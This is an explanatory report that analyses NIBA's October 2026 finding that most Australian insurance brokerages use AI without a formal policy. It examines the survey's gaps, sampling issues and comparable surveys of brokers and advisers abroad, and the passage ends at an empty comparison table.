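# AI use and AI policies in Australian insurance brokerages: NIBA's October 2026 research

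## Insurance broking in Australia and what an AI policy is

An insurance broker advises on and arranges insurance, and normally acts for the client rather than the insurer. Australian brokers work mainly for businesses, and their firms, known as brokerages, range from small regional offices to the local arms of multinationals. Many now use generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot that produces text, images or code on request. In October 2026 the National Insurance Brokers Association (NIBA), which represents brokers, reported that 91% of brokerages had engaged with AI and that most had no formal policy to govern it (San Jose, 2026, *Most brokerages experimenting with AI lack a formal policy to govern it*). Whether the lack of a policy matters depends partly on what client information a brokerage handles and what a written policy would add to its existing controls.

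### The broker's work

In a submission to a federal review of financial advice, NIBA (2022) divided a broker's job into five parts. The broker first identifies the client's risks, including any the client has not noticed or has left uninsured. The broker then works out which to insure and which to deal with in some other way. The broker next seeks quotes from insurers or their underwriting agencies, negotiates wording, exclusions and price, and places the cover, going overseas if no Australian insurer will take it. If the client suffers a loss, the broker argues the client's case during the claim. At renewal, the broker checks whether the client's circumstances have changed and looks for better terms elsewhere.

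An insurance agent, by contrast, works for one or more insurers. Brokers sometimes act for an insurer when providing a particular service, and they must then tell the client.

All of this requires the client to disclose a lot. NIBA gave the example of four people who buy apartments in the same Sydney building and take out the same kind of home and contents policy. One plans to let a bedroom through Airbnb, another owns a large art collection, a third will spend part of the year in London, and the fourth runs a cake-baking business on days off. NIBA argued that a standard policy might fail all four. The example also shows that after one conversation, a broker knows which apartment holds the art and which is empty for long periods.

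A client's file usually grows over time. To get quotes for a business, a broker typically sends several insurers its turnover, the value of its assets and its past claims. Placing the cover adds policy numbers and payment details. A claim can add photographs, invoices, correspondence about who was at fault and, if someone was hurt, medical reports. At renewal, the broker sends much of this out again with updated figures. Brokernote, a Melbourne company that sells software to brokers, lists dates of birth, tax file numbers, financial details and health information among the client details that the Privacy Act may cover. The list doesn't include a company's turnover or unsettled lawsuits, though the client would want both kept confidential.

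Jonathan Weekes, who heads BOXX Insurance's Canadian business, sees the main danger in general-purpose AI models. He argued in Insurance Business' *Brokers are embracing AI* (2026) that their makers did not design them with the confidentiality of insurance work in mind.

### NIBA and the size of the trade

NIBA lobbies governments, trains brokers, and runs awards and conferences, and its members subscribe to a code of practice. Its 2024–25 review counted 14,264 members: 11,220 brokers and 3,044 authorised representatives, a category explained below. It also counted 378 "principal members", apparently the member firms. NIBA's brokers handle 96% of the premium that passes through the broking trade, so it represents nearly all of the trade by premium, though perhaps not every firm.

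NIBA's *Data to Direction* (2026), published in June, gives the most detailed recent picture of that business. NIBA's partner in the research was Allianz Australia, an insurer that sells through brokers, and the research firm CoreData carried it out. The report combines a survey of brokers with international benchmarks and figures from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the soundness of insurers and banks. NIBA's chief executive, Klipin, wrote in *From intermediary to indispensable* that the association would use the data to keep advocating for the profession.

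In the year to June 2025, brokers handled A$35.6 billion of gross written premium, the total that insurers charge for the policies they write. That was 46% of Australia's A$77.9 billion general insurance market. General insurance covers property, vehicles, liability and similar risks, but not life or health. *Nearly half of Australia's general insurance running through brokers* (Libatique, 2026) reported that the brokers' part of the market had grown by 6.1% a year over a decade, slightly faster than the whole. Small and medium-sized enterprises made up 44% of brokers' clients, large corporations 20% and individuals 19.5%. Non-profit and public bodies made up most of the rest. Just over half of the policies were commercial.

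Nine NIBA members account for nearly all the premium in Australian insurance broking, with Steadfast Group on 34%, Marsh on 20% and Aon on 13%. Yet 622 intermediaries had placed business with APRA-authorised insurers as of June 2025, partly because Steadfast is a network of brokerages. One of the larger ones, Network Insurance House, places about A$900 million of premium, according to Wood's *AI is coming for insurance's middle*. A survey that counts brokerages gives a firm of three people the same weight as Marsh, so its percentages mainly describe smaller firms and may be a poor guide to how most of the premium is handled.

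### Licence holders and authorised representatives

A firm generally needs an Australian financial services licence (AFSL) to run a financial services business in Australia. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates conduct in financial services, issues these licences. General insurance is a financial product, so the requirement covers firms that recommend policies or arrange them for clients. According to ASIC's *Check if you need an AFS licence*, ASIC assesses whether an applicant is competent, has enough money and can meet a licensee's other obligations. The assessment applies to one point in time, and a licence does not guarantee the quality of the service. The licensee is responsible for maintaining standards afterwards, including in its use of new software.

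A broker can also work without a licence by becoming an authorised representative of a firm that has one. ASIC's *Appointing and ceasing authorised representatives* says the licensee must give the person or company a written notice naming the services it may provide, which can be some or all of those on the licence. The licensee must notify ASIC within 30 business days. With the licensee's written consent, the representative may authorise other individuals. Employees of the licensee do not need this appointment. Mondaq's *What is an authorised representative* notes that authorised representatives are typically separate businesses that have their own names, clients and premises and operate under the licensee's licence.

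NIBA found that 78% of brokerages hold their own AFSL. Most of the other 22% presumably work as authorised representatives. Steadfast owns a large group of this kind, Community Broker Network (CBN), which has more than 1,400 brokers.

This arrangement complicates any count of AI policies. A small brokerage that operates under a network's licence may have written no AI rules of its own but still be bound by the network's. Its owner could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether the brokerage has a policy.

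### What brokerages use AI for

Dylan Rodricks worked as a broker for more than seven years before founding InsurAI, a company that sells AI tools to brokers. In Insurance News' *Brokers benefit from natural-language AI assistants*, an article that InsurAI sponsored, Rodricks recalled spending most of the day reading policy documents, checking wordings, recording disclosures and moving between screens. Most AI products now offered to brokers are aimed at this work.

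Drafting is the most familiar use. More than 400 CBN brokers use COVA, a platform that writes client emails, summaries and pre-renewal reports, according to *CBN brings AI into everyday broker workflows* (San Jose, 2026). CBN says that users save more than five hours a week on average, and that a policy review that once took 30 to 45 minutes now takes less than one minute. These are CBN's own figures, and they don't show how often the faster review misses something the slower one would have caught.

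Microsoft gives the example of Gallagher, an international brokerage that uses Microsoft's software to summarise claims files, which often contain hundreds of notes. Gallagher reports that the job now takes minutes instead of an hour or two.

Comparing policy wordings is more central to a broker's expertise, because a small difference in wording can decide whether an insurer pays. MinterEllison's *AI and insurance broking* describes a New Zealand system called PolicyCheck, which starts from a list of the client's requirements that the broker and client check together. It then produces a table with the requirements down the side, the insurers across the top and a colour-coded summary of what each policy offers. Other tools answer questions about a single policy. Insurance News' *AI assistant 'tailor-made for brokers'* gives the example of a broker asking InsurAI's tool for the flood excess,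 the part of a flood loss that the client must bear, instead of searching 100 pages for it.

Data extraction saves retyping. Brokernote sells a program that reformats an insurer's PDF schedule, which lists what a policy covers and for how much, so that staff can copy it straight into WinBEAT, a broking system. Data extraction is now also used in underwriting. Libatique reports in *Hutch Underwriting launches AI service to automate broker placement* that Hutch Underwriting, an underwriting agency, has a service that reads a broker's emailed submission in any format and returns a quoted premium.

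Brokers also commonly use AI to take meeting notes. Airclerk sells a notepad that records a renewal call and turns it into a transcript, a list of actions and a follow-up email.

These tasks carry different risks. A clumsy email embarrasses the sender, but a misread flood excess may go unnoticed until after a flood. Recording a renewal call sends everything the client said to a software supplier, including remarks that a broker taking notes by hand would have left out. Newer products also do more without being prompted. COVA's "agent" can help prepare quotes and renewals semi-autonomously, and the broker is responsible for reviewing and signing off the result. Brokers can also start using AI without any of these specialist products, because a free general chatbot can draft, summarise and compare, though imperfectly. They can do this without the brokerage's owner knowing.

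### Policy, strategy and governance

A formal AI policy is a written, approved document that sets out which AI tools staff may use, for what, with which data and with what checks. Under the federal government's *AI policy guide and template* (2026), a chief executive or board approves the policy, a senior leader owns it, and the firm reviews it every year or after a serious incident. The template covers AI inside larger software packages as well as chatbots, but not ordinary spreadsheet formulas or simple "if–then" macros. Most of its text is general commitments to principles such as fairness, accountability and human oversight. A brokerage that only filled in the blanks would have a formal policy, but its staff would still not know whether they may put a claims file into ChatGPT.

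An AI strategy comes before a policy and sets out why the firm wants AI and where it means to use it. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024), a review of 23 licensed firms, includes a checklist for licensees that covers the two separately. One item is the firm's strategy for AI, now and in future. Another is whether the firm has turned that strategy into "clear expectations for staff", which is what a policy does.

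AI governance is wider than both and includes the policy, a named person in charge, risk assessment, training, records and review. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the government's main advice to organisations starting out with AI, lists writing a policy as one early step under the first of six practices. Other early steps include screening each use for risk, keeping a register of AI systems, testing them before and after they are put into use, and making sure a person can override them. Turning the policy into a full governance framework comes later.

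If the owners of a twelve-person brokerage want to halve the time spent on renewals and buy a comparison tool to do it, they have a strategy. They still have no policy if there is no written rule on whether staff may put an injured worker's medical report into a free chatbot. If they then write and sign a policy but train nobody and never check which tools people use, they have very little governance. Hamilton Locke's *Ctrl + Alt + Regulate*, a law firm's commentary on ASIC's review, notes this kind of failing among licensees, some of which did not apply their AI policies consistently.

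Many small firms probably rely on an informal understanding that nobody puts client names into ChatGPT. That may work well enough in an office of four where everyone heard the same conversation, but an unwritten rule is harder to pass on to a new employee and harder to prove to a regulator or to a client whose details have leaked. Firms can also borrow written guidance from another organisation. Connective's *AI Guardrails for Brokers* (2025), a sheet of dos and don'ts for mortgage brokers, tells them to replace names, birth dates and account numbers with placeholders before using a chatbot. A survey asking whether firms have a formal AI policy of their own would leave out a firm whose staff all followed such a sheet, but could count one with a template that nobody had read.

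## What NIBA's October 2026 research found

### The Gold Coast convention

NIBA held its sold-out 2026 convention, themed "Future Ready", at the RACV Royal Pines resort on the Gold Coast from 18 to 20 October. A few days before it opened, *NIBA to release final 2027 Code at sold-out Convention* (Cueto, 2026) named new AI research among the main attractions, along with a debate about disclosure and a new code of practice for brokers.

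NIBA's *2026 Convention Program* lists several sessions on AI over the three days. One was to cover choosing between AI tools, their governance, privacy and security risks, and how to develop an AI strategy. In another, two managers from DXC Technology were to discuss how brokers could use AI while keeping human oversight of it. A third was about insurers' use of AI to sort and decide claims. Brokernote's chief executive, whose company works with close to 100 brokerages, was listed in a series of short product pitches. Most of these speakers work for technology companies. None of the session descriptions mentions the new research, but NIBA may have presented it in one of the sessions for which the programme lists speakers but gives no description.

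*NIBA launches internship guide for brokerages as Gold Coast convention passes 1,000* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Klipin, NIBA's chief executive, took a show of hands on AI during the convention's opening address. A show of hands can't replace a survey, even in a crowd that size, because the people in the room had chosen to attend an event about the future of the trade, and some were insurers, suppliers or regulators.

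### The coverage and Klipin's comments

The 91% figure comes from San Jose's 26 October article in the trade publication Insurance Business. San Jose added that governance structures had not followed and that regulators were preparing to look more closely at how the industry manages AI.

A week earlier, Wood (2026) had similarly written in *Brokers are using AI but many brokerages haven't written the rules yet* that Australian data suggested staff were adopting AI faster than their firms, and that a change to the Privacy Act in December might force brokerage principals to act. It is unclear whether that data came from NIBA's research. If it did, the two articles rely on the same survey, so they do not independently confirm each other.

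In a later, undated Insurance Business video, *Brokers adopt AI faster than they build guardrails, NIBA finds*, Klipin said that adoption had outpaced risk frameworks and that brokers must own oversight before anything leaves the firm. The second remark makes the brokerage responsible for what AI produces, whoever supplied the software. In practice, a broker would probably read an AI-drafted email or policy comparison before the client sees it. That check could catch a misread flood excess, but it would come too late if an employee had already pasted a claims file into a free chatbot, unless Klipin's "anything" includes what staff type into the tool.

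The remark about pace is harder to support. A single survey can show that more brokerages use AI than have rules for it, but a claim about speed needs at least two measurements. With 91% already engaged, adoption has little room to grow by this measure. Brokerages could now be writing policies faster than they are taking up AI, and the October figures would not show it.

NIBA also has an interest in the subject, because it trains brokers and represents them to government. A gap between AI use and rules strengthens the case for more training and guidance. The full results are therefore worth seeing, though NIBA's interest is no reason to think the finding wrong. Members already had some guidance. In April 2025, NIBA and Allianz Commercial, part of the insurer Allianz, published a brokers' guide to using AI.

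### What is missing from the public record

The 91% is the only publicly documented number from the research. The share of brokerages without a formal policy appears only as "most", which could mean 51% or 95%. The title of the research, NIBA's partner in it, the number of brokerages that took part, the survey dates and the wording of the questions are unknown. A report or media release from NIBA would probably provide these details. None had surfaced by early December 2026, though NIBA may have published one or sent it to members.

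NIBA's earlier research cannot fill the gaps. The association has published a series of reports since late 2025, starting with *Ready or Reacting?* (2025), about the trade's prospects to 2035. *Complexity to Clarity* then used evidence from clients to argue for the value of brokers. *Data to Direction* came next, with research carried out by CoreData. A CoreData consultant spoke at NIBA's webinar on *Ready or Reacting?* (NIBA, 2025). There is no evidence that CoreData also ran the AI survey or used similar methods for it.

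The lack of results by firm size is a particular problem because nine NIBA members account for nearly all the premium in the trade. If those nine had sound policies and most small firms had none, most brokerages would lack a policy, but firms with one would handle nearly all the premium. If the large firms lacked policies too, the same headline result would reflect a much bigger problem.

The coverage also uses several terms for what brokerages lack. The headline over San Jose's article refers to a formal policy, while the summary refers to governance structures. Klipin spoke of risk frameworks, and the video's title uses "guardrails". A brokerage might have one of these without the others. Without the questionnaire, readers cannot tell whether NIBA asked about all of them or only about a policy document.

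### What "engaged with AI" can cover

"Engaged with AI" can describe very different amounts of use. It covers both an owner who spent one afternoon rewriting a letter with ChatGPT and a brokerage whose staff have used an AI platform for every renewal over the past year. Depending on the question's wording, it might also include an owner who watched a product demonstration and bought nothing, or an office whose email software gained an AI assistant in a routine update. San Jose's headline refers to brokerages "experimenting" with AI, which suggests lighter use than "engaged" does.

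Other surveys draw this distinction. *AI adoption insights*, a federal government report covering December 2025 to February 2026, separates limited, one-off use from broad adoption, in which a business has built AI into several parts of its work. Limited use was falling among Australian businesses, and broad adoption was at its highest level in seven months. IA Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Independent Agents Plan to Increase AI Use This Year* reports that 32% of American insurance agencies using AI were "just experimenting" and 8% had embedded it in daily workflows. If Australian brokerages were similar, the 91% would include many firms that hardly depend on AI, but NIBA's published survey results don't show whether this is the case.

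A count of firms also doesn't show how many people in each firm use AI. CBN would count as engaged, although most of its brokers do not use its COVA platform. Conversely, an owner may answer that the brokerage has not engaged with AI while two of its brokers use a chatbot every day, the pattern Wood's article describes. The 91% could therefore understate how many brokerages have somebody using AI and greatly overstate how many rely on it.

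The risk of having no AI policy depends partly on where a firm falls in this range. A brokerage that tried a chatbot once, on an invented client, has had little to govern. But even rare use can be risky, because a single upload of an injured worker's medical report can do lasting harm.

### Which brokerages "most" refers to

Whether most brokerages lack an AI policy can depend on whether the count includes those that have not engaged with AI. In a hypothetical trade of 100 brokerages, 91 have engaged with AI and 9 have not, and none of the 9 has a policy because they see nothing to govern. If 42 of the 91 (46%) also have no policy, then 51 of the 100 brokerages lack one, even though 49 of the 91 that have engaged with AI have one.

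The 9 non-users might have formal AI policies, because a written ban on staff using AI counts as a policy. If all 9 had such a ban, the 51 brokerages without a policy would make up 56% of the 91 that use AI.

San Jose's headline is "Most brokerages experimenting with AI lack a formal policy to govern it". The most likely reading is the literal one, that at least 46 of the 91 AI users have no formal policy, which makes the finding more serious. But headlines leave out detail, and the summary beneath doesn't specify which brokerages the claim about governance covers. "Experimenting" could also be one answer on a scale from first trials to daily use. If 40 of the 91 had chosen that answer, the headline would be true if just 21 of them had no policy, and it would not apply to the other 51 users.

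All of these are minimums. The published wording is equally consistent with a trade in which hardly any brokerage has a policy.

### How far the sample could mislead

A survey that questions only part of a population has sampling error, because a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at 0.91 and 100 respondents, the margin is 5.6 percentage points, so the true figure would probably be between 85% and 97%. With 400 respondents, the margin is 2.8 points and the range is 88% to 94%. In both cases, the great majority of brokerages would have engaged with AI.

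The finding that most brokerages have no AI policy is less certain, partly because the margin of error is widest for shares near one half. If 55% of the surveyed brokerages had no policy, the margin with 100 respondents would be about 10 points, so the true share could be as low as 45%. With 400 respondents, the range would be from just over 50% to about 60%. A result of 75% would indicate a majority with either sample. Knowing the missing percentage for policies would therefore be more useful than having a more precise version of the 91% figure.

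NIBA has only 378 principal members, so a survey of 400 brokerages would have to include non-members or businesses run by authorised representatives, or else count several people from the same firm. If it counted people, a large brokerage could appear many times in a figure described as a share of brokerages. A random sample of 100 of the 378 firms would cover more than a quarter of them, which would reduce the margin of error on the 91% from 5.6 percentage points to about 4.8.

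These margins apply only to random samples, and associations often survey whichever members are willing to answer. One example is NIBA's Broker Market Survey, a separate survey in which brokers rate insurers. For the 2026 round, the research company NielsenIQ emailed each broker a personal link (NIBA 2026). Brokers who completed the survey earned two points towards their professional training and a chance to win an A$500 prepaid card. Such incentives increase the number of replies, but the brokers who reply may still differ from those who don't.

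If NIBA recruited for the AI survey in a similar way, brokers interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. Suppose 83 of 100 brokerages use AI, and 60% of the users and 30% of the non-users reply. About 50 users and 5 non-users will respond, so the survey will show that 91% have engaged with AI, when the true figure is 83%. That 8-point error is larger than the sampling error in either example above, and sending the questionnaire to more firms would not reduce it.

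The direction of any bias in the policy result is harder to guess. An owner with no policy may be embarrassed and ignore the survey or claim to have one, and either would make the reported share without a policy too low. But an employee who has never seen the firm's policy may answer that there isn't one, which would make the share too high.

### Brokerages under another firm's licence

Authorised representatives could change the result considerably, because they may be bound by a licensee's AI policy without having one of their own. About one in five brokers is an authorised representative, according to Insurance News' *The Broker* (2026). A single licensee can be responsible for many businesses. For example, more than 190 companies work under McLardy McShane Partners' licence, according to NIBA.

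Suppose that 55 of the 100 brokerages in the invented trade report having no policy, including all 22 that work under another firm's licence. If the licensees' policies cover those 22, only 33 brokerages have no written rules, which is about a third rather than most. This is an extreme case because it requires every authorised representative to have answered no and every licensee to have a policy, and there is no public evidence for either. Some of those answers would also be a bad sign, since a broker who reports having no policy may not know about the one that applies.

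### The October 2025 survey

A year before the AI research, NIBA released *Ready or Reacting?* at its 2025 convention, in partnership with CBN. According to NIBA, the report drew on 418 survey responses from brokers and 13 interviews with industry leaders. Insurance News' *‘Call to action’* reported that 83% of respondents expected advances in technology and automation to have a significant impact by 2035, but only 61% felt prepared for it. NIBA said brokers had identified technology and automation as the top disruptive force for the coming decade.

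If the same people answered both questions, the 22-point difference is only the minimum share of brokers who expected a significant impact and felt unprepared for it. The share could have been as high as 39%, if everyone who felt unprepared also expected a significant impact.

Brokers felt about as prepared for other changes as for technology. Insurance News reported that 86% thought more regulation likely by 2035, while 62% felt their business was ready, a slightly wider gap than for technology. Another 76% believed that brokers must expand into new kinds of risk to stay relevant, and 64% felt prepared for the changing market. Because about six in ten felt prepared whatever the subject, the answers may reflect general confidence more than an assessment of each firm's software, staff or rules.

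The two surveys measure different things, so together they don't show that brokers worried about technology in 2025 and then adopted it without rules in 2026. The 2025 survey covered technology and automation in general, not just AI, and concerned conditions ten years away. The 2026 figure covers what brokerages have already done. An owner may also feel prepared without having a written policy, or have a thorough policy and still feel unready for 2035.

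The surveys may also have counted different things. *Ready or Reacting?* reported the views of individual brokers, several of whom could have worked for one firm, while the 91% is a share of brokerages. To measure a trend, NIBA would have to ask a comparable group of brokerages the same questions about AI use and written policies at least twice. The October figures could be the starting point if NIBA repeats the 2026 survey and publishes the questions.

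## What other surveys of brokers and advisers found

The closest comparisons with NIBA's result come from surveys of related jobs in Australia and of insurance brokers overseas. Australian mortgage brokers and financial advisers hold similarly private client information and are also regulated by ASIC. American and British insurance brokers do much the same work as Australian ones, under different laws. Most of these surveys share a weakness with NIBA's, because the organisations behind them have something to sell or promote.

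### Mortgage brokers and financial advisers in Australia

Connective is a mortgage aggregator, a company that connects brokers with lenders and supplies them with software and support. In February 2026 it released *The state of AI readiness*, which reports the results of a survey of more than 300 Australian brokers who arrange home, commercial and asset finance. The paper combines answers from Connective's members and other brokers. It does not give the size of each group, the survey dates or the exact questions.

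Of the brokers who replied, 37% used AI regularly and confidently, another 37% experimented with it occasionally and 14% used no AI tools. Most used free or basic subscriptions, and 65% had no AI strategy or documented plan. More than 40% had no AI governance, 11% had draft documents and 3% had a formal AI policy.

Those last three groups make up only a little over half of the brokers, and Connective does not explain what the others had. Some may have followed someone else's rules. According to The Adviser's *Brokers think AI will benefit their business but lack strategy*, aggregators typically offer their brokers standards for adopting AI. Mortgage brokers could therefore have no policy of their own and still work under written guidance, much like authorised representatives in insurance.

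The 3% also reflects how small these businesses are. Connective notes that most are led by their owner or a sole operator. Someone with no staff to instruct may see little point in writing a policy, although putting a client's bank statements into a free chatbot account is just as risky for a sole operator as for anyone else. Insurance brokerages are more likely to have staff, so a larger share of them probably have a policy.

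Connective has a commercial interest in these findings. Its report advertises demonstrations of its broker platform and offers a template for the AI policy that 97% of the brokers lacked. That doesn't make the percentages wrong, but an independent researcher might have asked those brokers what rules they followed before describing governance as the least mature part of their use of AI.

AI policies were much more common among financial advice firms. The software company intelliflo surveyed Australian advice firms in May 2026, and Martin (2026) reported the results in *AI use outpaces oversight as 90% of advisers question efficiency* on 20 October, the week of NIBA's convention. More than 80% of the firms used AI, most often for file notes, and fewer than half had formal policies on it. More than half of the respondents said the advice business was ultimately responsible for errors made by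 AI tools.

The report does not give the number of firms, and "fewer than half" could mean 49% or 20%. The headline's 90% combines advisers who took a negative view of their own efficiency with those who were neutral, and intelliflo sells software meant to make advisers more efficient. Its chief executive, Nick Eatock, said AI adoption was outpacing governance frameworks, which is almost exactly what Klipin said about insurance brokers.

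The difference between 3% and "fewer than half" may reflect what each survey counted as a policy more than differences between the two professions. In April 2025 the Financial Planning Standards Board, an international body for financial planners, found that 45% of advice practices had an AI policy but only 17% had a comprehensive one. A British survey of 200 advice professionals by the research firm NextWealth applied a stricter standard. Baxter's *Providers have 'clear role' to help advice firms with AI governance support* reported that fewer than 5% had a full AI policy, guidelines and a sign-off process.

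The board's figures also show how easily planned use can be counted as actual use. ifa's *The slippery slope of AI in advice* reported that 64% of practices were "using or planning to use" AI: 38% used it, 16% were piloting it and 10% intended to start within a year. The consultant Ben Marshan took this to mean that roughly half of financial planners used AI without a comprehensive plan. Subtracting the 17% with a comprehensive policy from the 64% gives 47%, which is close to Marshan's estimate but includes practices that had not started using AI. If only the 38% count as users, the share using AI without a comprehensive policy was between 21% and 38%.

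### Insurance agencies in the United States

The Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America represents independent agencies, which sell policies from a choice of insurers and do similar daily work to Australian brokerages. Its technology group, the Agents Council for Technology, published a survey of members in February 2026. IA Magazine reported that 13% of respondents had a formal AI policy, 23% were developing one and 55% had no written policy on AI use. It also reported that 31% were not using AI.

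The association emailed the survey to agencies of various sizes and did not publish the number of replies. The Big "I" Agents Council for Technology's *Tech Trends Report* (2026) puts the share with "no written policy or guidance" on staff use of AI at 56%. The one-point difference is trivial, but the words "or guidance" matter because even an informal sheet of dos and don'ts counts as guidance.

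The same agencies answered both questions, so the results give a minimum for how many used AI without a finished policy. About 63% described some use, from experiments to daily work, and 13% had a formal policy. Even if every agency with a formal policy used AI, 50 of every 63 users, or 79%, had no formal policy. Another 23% had a policy in development. If all of those agencies used AI too, 43% of users would still have had no policy, either finished or in development.

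ACT wants agencies to use more AI, and warns in its report that those that don't quickly work out how to use it are likely to fall behind. Its partners include software suppliers such as Applied Systems and Vertafore and insurers such as Travelers. Several contributors thanked in the report work for these suppliers, which would benefit from higher adoption but have no obvious reason to want the share of agencies with an AI policy to look low.

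The Big "I" also runs a larger survey, the Agency Universe Study, with partner insurers every two years, according to its *Future One Begins Work on 2026 Agency Universe Study*. Recamara (2026), in *Independent agency revenue rose at three in four firms*, reported that the share of agencies using AI had risen from 15% to 46% in two years, but the Big "I"'s *Agency Universe Study* page gives the 2026 figure as 54%. Use at least tripled with either figure, but the two add up to 100%, so somebody may have confused the agencies that use AI with those that don't.

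Both figures are well below the 63% in ACT's survey from the same year. ACT emailed members a survey about technology, and agencies interested in technology may have been more likely to reply. ACT also let respondents answer "just experimenting", and some owners might not count experimenting as using AI if they had to answer yes or no.

For its 2026 survey, Liberty Mutual, an insurer that sells through independent agencies, asked nearly 1,200 agency principals and staff about their own AI use and their agencies'. Independent Agent's *Agents Using AI Save 4 Hours a Week, Says Liberty Mutual Study* reports that 65% of respondents had used AI at work at least a few times in the past year. Only 14% said their agency had implemented an AI tool, and 18% said it had a well-defined policy on AI use.

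Liberty Mutual had also asked about use and policies in 2025, so its results can test the claim that adoption is outpacing the rules. Between the two surveys, the share of agents who used AI rose from 37% to 65%, while the share who reported a well-defined policy rose from 12% to 18%. This is much better evidence of a difference in pace than a single survey can provide, though only for American agencies.

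The true share of agencies with a well-defined policy could be higher or lower than 18%, because "well-defined" is a matter of opinion and some staff may not know about their agency's policy.

### Two British surveys that seem to contradict each other

In Britain, one survey found that 80% of insurance brokers were using AI, and another found that 80% had yet to implement it. The insurer RSA reported the first in *Strong take up of AI revealed among brokers*. The research company Censuswide questioned 200 UK brokers on 21 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and 80% said they were already using AI in their daily work.

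The second survey comes from Open GI, which sells software to brokers. Its *Only 20% of brokers working with AI* (15 May 2025) covers 207 broking firms, of which "as many as 80%" had not yet implemented AI. Insurance Post's *Only one fifth of brokers utilising artificial intelligence* reports that 52% had not adopted AI and another 30% were exploring it but had implemented nothing.

Growth in AI use between the two surveys can't explain the difference, because the earlier survey has the higher figure. Use would have had to fall sharply in 21 months, while repeated surveys elsewhere have found steep rises. Whalen (2026), in *AI usage in advice firms rises to 74% in one year*, reported that use among British financial advice firms had risen from 43% to 74% in a year, based on intelliflo's survey of 209 advice professionals.

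The survey dates may still have affected what respondents counted as AI. In August 2023 few brokers had much experience of generative AI, and some may have counted older software, such as automated quotation systems. RSA did not publish a definition of AI, so this is only a possibility. By 2025 an owner who had read about AI for two years might have expected more of a firm before saying it had implemented AI.

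The unit surveyed is a more convincing explanation, because RSA asked individual brokers about their work and Open GI asked about firms. In a hypothetical trade of 20 brokerages with four brokers each, suppose 16 brokerages have bought no AI tools, but three of the four brokers at each use ChatGPT on their own initiative. The other four brokerages have installed an AI tool that all their brokers use. Both British headlines would be true of this trade, because 64 of the 80 brokers (80%) use AI and 16 of the 20 brokerages (80%) have not implemented it.

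Something like this happens in practice. Liberty Mutual's 65% and 14% figures came from the same respondents in one survey, and Independent Agent reported that most AI use came from individual employees rather than the agency as a whole.

Survey results also depend on the verb in the question, even when the question is about the same person. A broker who asks a chatbot to improve an email has used AI, but few people would call that implementing it. In Connective's survey of mortgage brokers, 14% used no AI at all, while a third had not integrated it into their processes, according to Martin in *Brokers back AI but most still flying blind on strategy*. Open GI's respondents could choose "exploring", which many of RSA's AI users might also have chosen. Of those users, 48% used AI only occasionally, so about 42% of all the brokers RSA surveyed used it more often. Insurance Age's headline, *Majority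 of brokers using AI on a daily basis*, obscured this distinction by changing "daily workflows" to daily use.

Open GI's result also depends on firm size. AI was in place at 45% of national brokers but only 9% of regional and provincial ones, and the national brokers had more projects to come. National brokers must have given roughly 50 to 60 of the 207 answers for the overall figure to reach 18% to 20%. Insurance Age's *Only 20% of brokers working with AI* says that national brokers are typically the 50 largest in the country, so either nearly all of them took part or several people answered for the same firm. A sample that matched the trade, with its many small firms, would have produced a figure closer to 9%.

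In NIBA's survey, by contrast, 91% of brokerages had engaged with AI, although small firms probably dominate that count too. The 17 months between the two surveys must account for some of the difference, and the change of country may also contribute. But "engaged" is a much broader term than "implemented", so the figure would almost certainly have been lower if NIBA had asked brokerages whether they had implemented AI.

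### Why staff start before the rules exist

In 2026 the design firm Cake & Arrow published a report based on long interviews with 16 insurance agents and brokers in 13 American states. Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Agents Are Using AI Faster Than Their Firms Can Govern It* (2026) summarises what they said. Most worked in firms with informal AI governance or none. They used AI mainly to draft emails, summarise policies and compare quotes, and some did this through personal ChatGPT accounts that their employers could not see.

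The most direct reason was workload. An account manager for commercial clients did not know whether the firm allowed staff to use personal ChatGPT accounts. The manager was "honestly not sure how I'd manage a book this large without it" (a book is the set of clients one person looks after), and so avoided asking many questions. Asking could only make things worse for someone in this position, because if the firm said no, they would have the same workload without the tool.

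Other firms had given staff access to AI tools with little guidance and left them to learn from colleagues. Some staff were unsure whether they were allowed to use the AI tools already on their work computers. According to Cake & Arrow, people turned to outside tools more because nobody had given them direction than out of recklessness.

Managers may also have reasons to tolerate unauthorised tools. Cake & Arrow found that the people most likely to use them were often among the most productive. If the owner of a small brokerage discovers that its best broker relies on a private chatbot, the owner would lose output by banning it and risk a leak by allowing it, and may put off the decision.

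A report by the Big “I” Agents Council for Technology describes similar pressures. It attributes unapproved AI use more to pressure to be productive than to bad intentions, and adds that some staff are worn out by constant system changes and retraining. If an agency blocks a tool, employees may use it on their own phones or computers and bring the results back to work, so the council recommends combining any restrictions with approved alternatives, training and a clear explanation of the risks.

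Firms also have reasons to be late in writing AI policies. A broker can open a chatbot account in a few minutes without anyone's approval, while a policy needs an owner who understands AI well enough to make decisions about it. In Liberty Mutual's survey, only 29% of agency principals said they knew enough about AI to make business decisions about it, up from 26% a year earlier. One mortgage broker in Connective's survey said, "I don't know where to start." ACT found that many agencies lack dedicated IT staff and often haven't written down their working methods. A firm that hasn't documented how it does renewals will find it hard to specify where staff may use AI in them.

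Sixteen interviews are useful for discovering reasons like these, but they are too few to measure reliably how common each one is. If 10% of agents had a particular reason for using a private chatbot, a random sample of 16 would have an 81% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A reason that applied to 17% of agents would still have about a 5% chance of not coming up. Cake & Arrow's sample was probably not random, since people who agree to a long interview about AI are likely to have something to say about it.

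The interviews also can't show that a lack of rules caused the unapproved use. That would require a comparison with similar firms that had clear rules, where the account manager with too many clients might have used ChatGPT anyway. Cake & Arrow itself cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 88% of employees whose companies provided AI tools also used personal ones for work. Cake & Arrow concludes that firms get little value from AI because of failures in design and investment. As a design firm, it has an interest in that conclusion, though it may be right.

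The report's main statistic was also out of date. It said that only 8% of independent agents used AI daily, citing Liberty Mutual. The figure matches Liberty Mutual's 2025 study of 1,242 agencies, described in Insurance Journal's *AI for Agents* (2025). In the 2026 study, 41% of agents used AI at least weekly, up from 18%.

### Which results are comparable

The table shows the main results. Its last column gives the smallest possible share of AI users without a finished policy, assuming that only AI users had policies. The true shares are probably higher, because some firms that don't use AI have policies that restrict or ban it.

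| Survey | Who answered, and when | AI use | Formal policy | AI users without one, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
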